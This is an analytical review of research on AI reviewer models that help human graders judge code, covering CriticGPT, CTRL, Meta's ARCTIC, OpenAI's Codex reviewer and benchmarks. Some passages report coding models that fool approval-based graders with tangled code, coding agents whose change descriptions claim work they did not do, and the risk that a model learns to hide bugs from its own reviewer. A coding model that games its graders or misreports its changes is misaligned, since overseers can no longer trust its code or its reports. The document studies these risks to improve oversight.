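These figures show which critique contractors preferred when they could see a description of the known bug, not the share of bugs each critic found. The set of natural bugs is also biased, because it includes only bugs that a grader had already noticed and explained. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human approval, so some of its bugs may be of the kind that Wen and colleagues observed, which survive because people don't notice them. The test set contains few if any of those.

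McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. Each contractor started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, change or delete its comments or add new ones. Contractors preferred these joint critiques to an unassisted person's in 60.4% of comparisons. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), leads with this figure, but it is no higher than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone.

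Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that covered about as much as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. They often deleted the model's comments and seldom added new ones, which agrees with Leike's argument that checking a reported bug is easier than finding it. It also means that if CriticGPT missed a bug, the team would usually miss it too.

### Answers that a grader had called flawless

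In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues looked for problems that graders had overlooked by running CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the answers were not about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

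The fourfold difference probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT had reported a problem, whereas the 6% seems to cover all answers labelled flawless. If CriticGPT had flagged half of the answers and the rest were fine, the comparable figure would be 12%. Some contractors may also have accepted a wrong criticism, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. Even so, the experiment found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. A reviewer model can be useful for choosing which old labels to recheck even if it is wrong most of the time.

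### Where the help ran out

An appendix to the paper reports an experiment that is closer to actual RLHF labelling than the main experiments. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem passed its tests, and they could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques from a reviewer model made no significant difference.

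McAleese and colleagues suspect that the reviewer model had too little computing power. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so they had sampled it many times to get a correct solution for each pair, while the reviewer model had one attempt at each critique. The reviewer model was also an early version without the search procedure. A stronger one might well have helped. But this was the only experiment in the paper that measured whether graders picked the better program, and its result is a reason not to assume that better critiques lead to better labels.

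The other limits concern size. About 95% of the altered answers were at most 660 tokens long, and the paper notes that there was "no multi-file support and no repository navigation". CriticGPT was given only one block of code. McAleese and colleagues also did not study bugs that are spread over many lines. In the earlier example of two files that use different units for a session's length, CriticGPT would have been given at most one of the files.

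Ideally, McAleese and colleagues would have trained one coding model on labels from assisted graders and another on labels from unassisted graders, then compared the code the two models write, but they could not afford this test. They instead assumed that catching more bugs produces better training data, and so a better model. They note that this assumption could fail if a reviewer model removes some human biases but introduces consistent new ones.

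Such a bias might look like some of the comments in the published samples. CriticGPT flags one function for having no error handling for text it can't encode, and another for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for more. If graders acted on such comments thousands of times, a coding model might learn to add defensive code throughout its programs.

### Rewarding a critique for the repair it leads to

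*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human rankings with a test suite, in a method called CTRL. A reviewer model reads a contest problem and an attempted solution, then writes a critique containing an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A coding model, which does not change during training, reads the critique and rewrites the solution. The critique gets a reward of 1 if the new solution passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The training set had 18,820 problems.

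Most critiques from an untrained model don't lead to a better solution, so the training has two stages. In the first, the model is given the results of running the attempted solution, such as an input that failed and the expected output. It uses these results to write a critique, but doesn't mention that it had them. Xie and colleagues then trained the reviewer model to write the same critiques without the test results.

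The second stage is reinforcement learning. The reviewer model writes eight critiques of the same solution, and each one leads to its own revision. The training compares each critique with the others in its group:

A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the critique's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight critiques lead to a passing solution, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The two successful critiques get about +1.7 each, and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

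On CodeContests, a collection of hard contest problems, Xie and colleagues counted how often a single revision repaired a wrong solution and how often it broke a correct one:

| Source of the critique | Wrong solutions repaired | Correct solutions broken | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | – | – | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| CTRL after the first stage | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
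| CTRL after both stages | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |

(All percentages are shares of all solutions.)

The second stage added 3.4 percentage points, about 2.2 of which came from breaking fewer correct solutions. With GPT-4o's critiques, the coding model repaired slightly more wrong solutions than it did with CTRL's, but it also broke more than twice as many correct ones. The coding model may break a working program when it acts on an invented bug, so the reward sets the balance between bugs caught and bugs invented, which McAleese and colleagues had to set by hand.

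After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of solutions were correct, about double the starting figure. The reviewer model also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger coding model than the one it had trained with, from 20.61% to 25.45% in five rounds. Qwen2.5-Coder gained 3 percentage points or less on two collections of easier problems. These models are old, and current ones start from much higher scores.

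McAleese and colleagues mostly measured what people thought of CriticGPT's critiques. Xie and colleagues filled part of that gap with CTRL by measuring the code that resulted from critiques, and they found that more of it worked. But they did not train the coding model, so without the reviewer model it would write the same programs as before. They also used no human graders, and their method needs a test suite for every training problem.

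*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports a similar benefit from reviewer models on larger projects. Small reviewer models gave strategic advice to six coding models while they worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source repositories. The advice raised the share of problems solved by between 5.6% and 16.0%.

A critique that helps a coding model may still mislead a person. Xie and colleagues give an example in which a program should count the substrings that meet at least one of two conditions. It adds the number that meet the first to the number that meet the second, so it counts twice any substring that meets both. The critique mentions the overlap, but it also wrongly claims that the program fails to consider every substring and recommends checking them all one by one. A coding model that followed this advice could write a correct but slower program and receive the full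 reward. On one of the benchmarks, solutions revised with CTRL ran out of time in 16.6% of cases, compared with 10.5% for first attempts, so advice of this kind may be common.

*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that as training made reviewer models' critiques more helpful for revisions, the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lagged behind, and in some runs training collapsed. A grader choosing between two programs needs help judging correctness more than suggestions for a rewrite.

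One remedy is to base the reward on whether the reviewer's claim is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a reviewer model reads a short function and either declares it correct or supplies an input that it claims will make the function fail. A program runs the function and a correct reference version on that input, and the claim counts only if the results differ. The bugs come from small automatic edits, such as a changed comparison or a range that is off by one. Half of the functions are correct, so that the model does not learn to call everything buggy.

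Declaring a function correct always earns a reward of 0.3, a valid failing input earns a larger reward r, and an invalid one earns nothing. Claiming a bug therefore has the higher expected reward only if the chance of supplying a valid failing input is above 0.3/r, which is 30% if r is 1. The method needs a reference version of the function, which a grader of new software doesn't have, but the grader could still run the input and see whether the result makes sense.

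## Summaries and smaller parts that help a person understand code before judging it

A grader who is given a list of bugs like CriticGPT's still has to work out the rest of the program alone. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs that contained planted problems. The developers started some reviews from ChatGPT's comments and did others with no help. The median review caught 50% of the planted problems either way. ChatGPT's comments covered 42% on average, and the developers mostly stayed near the lines it had commented on. They were no faster or more confident with these comments than without help, even when the researchers instead gave them a list of every planted problem. Tufano and colleagues suggest that such a list didn't raise confidence because it highlights problems without making the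 program easier to understand.

A grader judging a change to many files must first know what the code is meant to do, or they can't tell what counts as a mistake. They also need to know how the work is split across the files to tell what else a fault might affect. Because they can't read everything, they need to know where to look.

Developers describe much the same needs. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what makes AI-written changes to several files hard to review. Two of the themes were that coding models don't explain their choices or assumptions, and that they present risky code and routine code with the same apparent confidence. The practitioners helped design a tool that shows an overview of the change, then single files, then short passages. Of 43 practitioners who later saw a demonstration, 63% expected it to reduce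 their effort, but nobody measured whether it helped them find bugs.

Without such guidance, the order of the files can determine which ones a person reads carefully. Review tools commonly list files alphabetically, and earlier files tend to get more attention, according to *Does Order Matter?* (2026). One reviewer quoted in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) said, "I just skip if I get too tired."

### Splitting a program into parts

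Rewriting code as smaller named parts can show how it divides its work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried this in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), before their experiment on programs that mislead graders. GPT-4 wrote solutions to contest problems, then split each one into functions and described what each function should do. An automatic check compared the outputs of the two versions on test cases to catch changes in the program's behavior.

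There are many ways to split a program, and some make it harder to follow. Wen and colleagues measured the value of a split by how quickly and how well a person could repair the program:

η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here A is the split program, Aₜ is that program after a person has worked on it for time t, eval is the share of tests it passes, and T is the time limit. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests and the limit is 60 minutes. A split that lets a person repair it fully after 10 minutes has a value of 10 × 0.4 + 50 × 1 = 54. A split that delays the same repair until minute 40 has a value of 40 × 0.4 + 20 × 1 = 36.

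The researchers collected such values from real repairs, along with people's comments on how each split had helped or hindered them. They then put five pairs of better and worse splits into GPT-4's instructions as examples. GPT-4 used these to criticise a first attempt at a split, rewrite it and choose the best of several candidates. This is a light form of training, in which the model learns from examples in its instructions without any change to its weights.

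Thirty Python programmers tested the result on 30 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, spending 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists. With the original programs, experts fully repaired 56.7% and non-experts 30%. With the split programs, the figures rose to 90% and 63.3%, so non-experts with help did about as well as experts without it. Non-experts also worked faster, reaching an average of 68% of tests passed in 12 minutes instead of 40. Splitting the programs helped very little on easy problems.

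The published examples suggest why splitting helped. In one program, the split put two special cases into their own functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. In a puzzle about doors that affect one another, the function name toggle_single_door made it obvious that the program treated each door separately.

When people compared two splits without repairing either program, their predictions of which would help them more matched the measured result 49.5% of the time, about chance. GPT-4 with the five examples reached 78.1%. Developers who train a model to write summaries that graders like may therefore learn little about which summaries improve the graders' judgment.

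Wen and colleagues did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Splitting might help with some of these, because the model in their later experiment fooled its graders partly by writing tangled code with few functions. But the splitting study measured repairs rather than choices between two versions, and it used single programs with tests. An application is already divided into files, and if all of them were rewritten for every judgment, the grader would have to trust that the rewritten application matched the original.

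### Purpose, departures from it and places to read

Meta's ARCTIC system leaves the code unchanged and puts an explanation beside it. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe three main components, which they call intent, drift and spotlight.

*Intent* is the reason for a change. A summary might mention a new five-second timeout on calls to an outside service, whereas the intent is to stop the application from hanging when that service doesn't respond. ARCTIC infers intent from the developer's conversation with the coding model, the title and description of the change, and any plans or linked tasks. It doesn't use the code itself, because it might then infer a purpose that fits whatever the coding model wrote.

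*Drift* is the gap between that intent and the code. One model reads the diff, without the conversation or description, and lists what the code changes. Another model compares the list with the intent and gives a score from 0 (full agreement) to 100. The score rises when the coding model has ignored part of the request or added something risky that nobody asked for, but not when the additions are harmless or useful.

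*Spotlight* picks out the few places in the code that most deserve a person's attention. One pass proposes places, a second checks them, and the system ranks those that pass by severity. It favours correctness, security and performance because Meta's reviewers do. Security made up 19.1% of the human review comments that Maddila and colleagues classified, but only 2.0% of those from Meta's existing AI reviewer, which wrote far more about style and good practice.

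Separate evidence supports drawing on the conversation. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave reviewer models the trajectory of a change, the record of everything the coding model did while making it. The reviewer models raised 23.0% of the issues on a reference list with only the diff and the repository, 25.9% with the full trajectory, and 29.0% with just the coding model's messages. In one case, the coding model wrote that its new code would still respect users' custom settings, and the reviewer model tested that claim and found it false. The study had no human reviewers, and a model wrote the reference list.

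### An example with 40 files

Suppose that a company sells subscriptions and a developer asks a coding model to let customers pause them. The resulting diff touches 40 files: 12 with tests, 9 with translations, 8 for screens, 6 for emails, 3 for the database and 2 for billing. It changes 2,600 lines, which would take 13 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. A system like ARCTIC might show the grader this:

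| Part | What the grader sees |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Customers who might otherwise cancel can pause for up to three months. They pay nothing while paused. |
| Summary of the code | Adds a "paused" status with an end date. Adds buttons to pause and resume. Makes the nightly billing job skip paused subscriptions. Emails customers a week before a pause ends. Raises the number of retries after a failed card payment from three to five. |
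| Departure from the purpose | Nobody asked for more payment retries, and the new number applies to all customers. |
| Places worth reading | 1. The check in the nightly billing job, where a mistake would charge paused customers. 2. The calculation of the end date, which must enforce the three-month limit. 3. The database update that gives every existing subscription a status. |

The three places might total 150 lines and take 45 minutes to read. The grader can also reject the extra retries without reading any billing code, because the summary and the purpose are side by side. In an ordinary diff, that change might be one altered digit among 2,600 lines.

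### How accurate the three parts are

Intent is the most reliable part. On 121 AI-written changes, about 88% of the purposes that the better version of ARCTIC inferred matched ones a researcher had listed, and it found about the same share of all the purposes the researcher had listed. A language model judged the matches.

For drift, Maddila and colleagues divided the scale into five bands and compared the system's scores with people's on 118 changes. The system chose the same band 64.4% of the time and was usually close when it didn't. It recognised very good and very bad matches well, but of the 25 changes people had put in the second-worst band, it placed only 9 there. Graders arguably need the score most for changes in the middle of the scale.

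Spotlight is much weaker. On 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real issue, it reported 9.7% of the known issues, compared with 3.3% for the existing AI reviewer. The five places it ranked highest included the location of a real defect in 9.8% of these changes. Some of its other reports may have been valid, since human reviewers also miss issues. Still, a grader who read only the highlighted places would usually miss the problem a colleague had found.

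Spotlight also flagged 58% of the 208 changes as needing some comment, against 24% for the existing reviewer. Part of that gain comes from flagging more changes of every kind. The published totals imply that Spotlight flagged about 38% of the 90 changes with no known issue, while the existing reviewer flagged about 5%.

### What happened at Meta

Meta introduced the system in stages in spring 2026. Engineers gave the inferred intent 101 approvals and 11 rejections, an approval rate of 90.2%. The rate includes only engineers who chose to respond, and they rated whether the inferred intent was right, not whether it helped them find a fault.

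Maddila and colleagues compared 193 pairs of successive versions of the same change to see whether the drift score affected what authors did. Drift fell by an average of 11.8 points between versions. Some of this fall might have happened anyway, because the researchers selected pairs whose first version scored above 25, and noisy scores that start high tend to fall. Authors who saw the score reduced drift by 5.8 points more than those who didn't. However, authors had chosen whether to use the new interface, and the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.026 in a one-sided test and 0.063 in a second test).

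Meta also let some authors merge changes without a colleague's prior review. If drift was low and Spotlight highlighted nothing, the author could declare the change correct. About 76% of the changes declared correct were merged without prior review. It therefore matters that Spotlight highlighted nothing in about 42% of the test changes with a known issue.

Maddila and colleagues have so far attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but the engineers who wrote the changes or their coworkers later undid 0.33% of them, about twice the usual 0.17%. The paper doesn't give the number of self-reviewed changes. The rate could mean one reversal in 300 changes or ten in 3,000, and only the second would be much evidence of harm.

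Maddila and colleagues say employee contract law prevents them from releasing the data, even in anonymised form. Outsiders therefore can't relabel the test changes, see how serious the missed issues were, run a newer model on the same set, or check how hard anyone looked for defects before attributing none. The published results also don't compare how many faults people catch with and without the system, which is the comparison that matters most for training.

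### When the summary leaves out the fault

In the paused subscriptions example, suppose the company charges annual customers through a separate renewal job. The coding model didn't edit that job's file, so paused annual customers still get charged. Every sentence in the summary is true, including the one saying that the nightly billing job skips paused subscriptions, but a grader who reads it will probably conclude that the billing work is done. Without the summary, the same grader might have wondered how billing worked and checked the code.

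The main objection to summaries is that a fault the summary omits becomes harder to find, and the reader may feel surer of having understood the code. This objection holds only if models write summaries that omit faults and people are misled by them.

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-written summaries by planting a fault in a program and checking whether the summary changed. When they altered a function to return the last item in a collection instead of the smallest, GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest. Some summaries missed the fault because they were too general, and others, like this one, because they described what the code was apparently meant to do. On short programs written by people, GPT-4's summaries revealed 49.3% of the faults and the newer GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. In a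 separate set, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for the most complex programs. The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on those.

The second kind of failure could also hide drift. ARCTIC's summarising model isn't given the conversation, but names and comments in the code still hint at the code's purpose. If the model describes that purpose instead of what the code does, the comparison will show no gap.

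A coding model's description of its own changes can also be wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, estimated that 1.7% of 23,247 such descriptions clearly did not match the code. Among 432 full or partial mismatches they classified by hand, 45.4% claimed changes the model had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Their automatic measure relied on rough signs, such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test file had changed, so it would not detect a subtle omission like the renewal job.

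No published experiment seems to have tested whether incomplete summaries of multi-file changes mislead people. The closest is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result), and asked them whether the assertion was right. Some programmers also saw a comment explaining the assertion, and some of these comments were deliberately incomplete. For example, when an assertion required a sorted list of unique items, the incomplete comment mentioned the sorting but not the uniqueness.

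Comments gave no overall benefit, even when they were exact. The programmers judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with incomplete comments, compared with 62.7% with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, although they did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Yet they were more confident with an incomplete comment (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99). This fits the objection, but on a very small scale. A person can compare one comment with one line of code, whereas a grader with 40 files needs the summary much more and is much less able to check it.

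More explanation may also raise trust without helping people spot bad advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) found that 34 participants trusted an AI reviewer most when it gave full explanations, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations helped anyone catch a wrong recommendation.

An experiment on fact-checking suggests that it is better to show people evidence than a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by a language model were accurate. People relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and reasoning, and more appropriately when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, although even this help stopped working as they gained practice. ARCTIC's drift score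 resembles the verdict. For code, the evidence would be the relevant lines or the output of a test. A list of every file that charges a card, with the changed files marked, would have led the grader of the subscription change to the annual renewal job.

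## Codex code review and SWE-Review, which search and run the whole repository

To find the annual renewal job in the paused-subscriptions example, a reviewer model has to open files that the diff doesn't touch, which CriticGPT could not do. The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, can search the repository, follow a changed function to the places that call it, and run the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built this reviewer and how developers responded to it.

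### From one block of code to a repository

Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines, which is the fastest way to review a change. OpenAI instead gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it execute code, and it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI improved the results further by training a model specifically to review code, as part of GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and its successor.

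CriticGPT's longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. A reviewer with access to the repository can catch more bugs and invent fewer, because it can check what it would otherwise have to guess. In the example of two files that use different units for a session's length, a reviewer that sees only one file must either raise a speculative warning or stay silent. A reviewer that can open the second file can tell whether there is a bug. Some tradeoff remains when developers instruct the Codex reviewer to report only certain, critical bugs or to share everything it finds. The first setting gives up some recall, and the second gives up some precision.

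OpenAI tested the trained reviewer, GPT-5-Codex, on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and experienced software engineers rated each comment for correctness and importance (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). GPT-5 with only the diff made many high-impact comments but also many false ones. GPT-5-Codex's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. The two reviewers differed in both training and repository access, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. The engineers also rated only the comments made, so bugs that both reviewers missed did not affect the results.

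The engineers' ratings are uncertain. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they had not written the code and did not maintain it. Graders in RLHF are in the same position. Trębacz also recalled dismissing comments on familiar code as wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that Codex was right. In practice, this limits Leike's argument that a person can easily check a bug once a model has pointed it out.

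### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the reported bug is real, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it isn't. C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids. C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, which the reader bears whether or not the bug is real. C_false alarm is the further damage that a wrong comment does.

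Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If P is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

60P − 5 − 15(1 − P) = 75P − 20

This is positive when P is above 20/75, or about 0.27, so a comment can be worth making even if it is probably wrong. On average, a comment saves 17.5 minutes when P is 0.5 and loses 5 minutes when P is 0.2.

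The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers, as these invented cases show:

| Reported problem | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to check | Minutes lost to a false alarm | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug, easy to check | 60 | 5 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary bug, hard to check | 60 | 60 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Serious bug, hard to check | 600 | 60 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Spelling mistake in a comment | 2 | 5 | 15 | Never worth it |

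The last row matches an example from Trębacz and colleagues, a typo in a personal research notebook. The reviewer may be right about the typo and still waste the reader's time. The second row resembles their example of a comment that takes an hour to investigate, where the benefit only equals the effort of checking, even if the comment is certain to be correct. A reviewer that can run code has an advantage here because it can give the reader an input that triggers the bug, which may cut an hour of checking to five minutes.

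OpenAI chose to accept somewhat lower recall so that developers would trust the comments. It reasoned that people bypass a safeguard if it is slow or noisy, and it then catches nothing.

### Why training needs a different reviewer

When OpenAI trains a model to write code, it wants automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and it tolerates false alarms. These checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what a developer wanted. The reviewer shown to developers must handle incomplete requests and changing conventions, and developers stop trusting it if it is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a single reviewer used for both jobs could fail at both.

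An invented example shows why training can tolerate more false alarms. A cautious reviewer flags 40% of faulty programs and 5% of sound ones, while a sensitive reviewer flags 90% and 30%. Training penalises every flagged program. With the cautious reviewer, 95% of sound programs and 60% of faulty ones escape the penalty, a difference of 35 percentage points. With the sensitive reviewer, 70% and 10% escape, a difference of 60 points. The sensitive reviewer separates good programs from bad more clearly, even though it wrongly flags more sound ones.

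If 90 of 100 changes are sound, the sensitive reviewer flags 27 sound changes and 9 faulty ones, so three of every four flags a developer sees would be false. The cautious reviewer flags 4 or 5 sound changes and 4 faulty ones.

The argument for a sensitive reviewer in training assumes that its false alarms fall fairly evenly on sound programs. If one style of code draws fewer of them, training pushes the coding model towards that style, as might have happened with CriticGPT's requests for extra error handling. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against a reviewer may write overly cautious or stylised code. They therefore train the developer-facing reviewer as a separate task and monitor how well it grades Codex's own code. They present this separation as a design judgment and report no experiment that trains coding models against each kind of reviewer.

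A grader who labels code for RLHF doesn't quite fit either case. False alarms waste the grader's time, as they do a developer's, and any that the grader believes become wrong labels. But the grader's labels also affect everything the trained model later writes, so a missed bug does more harm than it would in a single project. The best setting for graders could therefore lie somewhere between OpenAI's two, but its published figures don't show where.

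### What developers did with the comments

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI it reviewed every pull request. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

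Trębacz and colleagues take the two rates as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on Codex's code as on people's. This matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. It could miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, or learn during training to write code that passes its own review.

The rates are weak evidence against that risk because they cover only bugs that the reviewer reported. Suppose Codex made ten bugs, the reviewer reported six and authors fixed three. If Codex then made five more bugs that it had learned to hide from the reviewer, authors would still act on half of the comments. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this directly. Authors also often make the change with Codex's help, so an accepted comment doesn't always mean that a person has confirmed the bug.

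### Why open-source projects show a much lower rate

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports far less success for AI reviewers. In 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

It is tempting to put the 16.6% next to OpenAI's 46% and 53%, but they count different things:

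| | Trębacz and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate covers | All comments | Only comments that propose replacement code |
| What counts as success | The author changes the code | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original |
| Reviewers | One product, tuned to avoid false alarms | AI products from many vendors, and people |
| What the two rates compare | AI comments on model-written and human-written code | Suggestions from AI and from people |
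| Rates | 46% and 53% | 16.6% and 56.5% |

In particular, OpenAI's 53% is not a rate for human reviewers. It describes an AI reviewer's comments on code that people wrote.

The stricter definition lowers the open-source figure. If an AI reviewer finds a real bug and the developer fixes it differently, Zhong and colleagues count the suggestion as not adopted, while OpenAI would count the comment as a success. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions, developers had used a different fix in 24.0% of cases. If that held for all unadopted suggestions, counting these fixes would raise the AI rate from 16.6% to about 37%. That estimate is probably too high, because the sample includes only suggestions that somebody answered, and about 85% of AI-started conversations ended after the first comment.

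Zhong and colleagues also counted how often a later change addressed a comment, whatever form the comment took. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led directly to such a change, compared with 24.5% when AI reviewed it. The gap is smaller on this measure, but people's comments were still about twice as likely to lead to a change. AI reviewers did slightly better on model-written code, at 30.9%, although that figure comes from only 928 conversations.

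Selection also raises the human rate. People proposed replacement code in 20.8% of their conversations, compared with 56.6% for AI reviewers. A person unsure of the right fix can ask a question instead, and people often did. Almost a third of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, while over 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or possible improvements.

These differences don't account for all of the AI suggestions that developers left out. The most common reason was that the code was incorrect, at 28.7% of the sample, and another 16.4% of the suggestions were unnecessary. The AI suggestions that developers did adopt tended to add more lines and more complicated logic than people's suggestions. A coding model trained on whether developers accept such suggestions might learn to write longer code.

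### How many known bugs a reviewer finds

Adoption rates don't measure how many bugs a reviewer misses. To estimate recall, researchers need a list of known bugs. Trębacz and colleagues used comments that an earlier reviewer model had made and people had confirmed as correct, then measured how many of these issues the newer reviewer found with different amounts of computing. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, the newer reviewer found a large share of the serious issues. More computing mostly reduced false alarms.

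The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in model-written code. Its recall also fell faster on model-written code when it had less compute for reasoning, so a company that cut this compute to save money would lose the most recall on the code its AI wrote. The reason isn't clear. The reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs as the model that wrote the code, or the bugs that remain in Codex's code may be harder to find.

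If a reviewer reports a bug that isn't on the list, this kind of test can't count it as a new discovery, so somebody has to check whether the bug is real. OpenAI's list also started from the output of an earlier reviewer model, so it leaves out bugs that model could not detect.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark that depends less on earlier reviews. It has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source repositories. Human reviewers spotted some of the bugs before the change was merged. Others came to light only later, and Yang and colleagues traced the fix back to the change that had introduced the bug. They gave each reviewer model the repository as it was at the time, with the change and its description, without indicating that there was a bug. The model then ranked its findings by severity.

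The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The second figure is more interesting for training because the people responsible for the code had missed those bugs. If a grader would miss them too, a reviewer that finds almost two thirds of them could change many labels. However, whoever wrote these changes had not been trained to win approval, unlike Wen and colleagues' coding model.

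Reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 further changes from a large company's private repositories. These repositories can't have been in the models' training data, but their bugs also more often required knowledge of the wider project. Reviewers did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of work, and on bugs they could recognise only by reasoning about distant code. The typical open-source change in the benchmark was 189 lines long, so even the 71.9% result came from a much easier job than reviewing a new application.

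Being able to run code also helped less than one might expect, because the reviewers seldom did it. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, while Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Some reviewers accepted a misleading description of the change or a wrong comment in the code, which a test might have exposed. Instructions that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by only 10%. Using several reviewer models together gave a 4.7% improvement at more than five times the cost.

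A reviewer can score much lower against a different list of issues. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the review modes of Codex and GitHub Copilot, both running GPT-5.6 Sol, raised only 23.0% of the listed issues in model-written changes. The list came from comparing each change with a separate reference solution and averaged 2.6 issues per change. It is meant to cover every important shortcoming of a change, whereas CRBugBench tests for one bug that somebody considered worth fixing. The code's origin may also matter, as it did in OpenAI's budget test.

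### What the repository doesn't contain

A reviewer can search every file and still not learn why a team does something a certain way. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example from OpenAI's code. One program sends a message named "rawResponseItem/completed". Because the message is marked as experimental, renaming it looks like harmless cleanup, and the program still compiles. But another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the message.

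Teams can now write such requirements in a file that the Codex reviewer reads. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report when it had the rules, compared with 58.3% without them. The tests covered requirements that somebody had already written down, so the 98% measures how well the reviewer follows guidance. Broad rules produced needless comments, and Srikanth recommends short rules that apply to a particular part of the code and name a safe alternative.

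The same approach could help graders with the insurance and aircraft-maintenance conventions described earlier. A specialist could write each rule once, and graders without that knowledge could use it on many programs. They would have to trust the specialist's rule, but would no longer depend on the reviewer model having learned the convention.

### When silence looks like approval

As the reviewer improves, people have less reason to read the code themselves. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see this happen. The company monitors how many bugs still get through and reports that fewer merged changes have needed later fixes. It gives no figure, and other improvements to Codex over the same period could have contributed to the decline.

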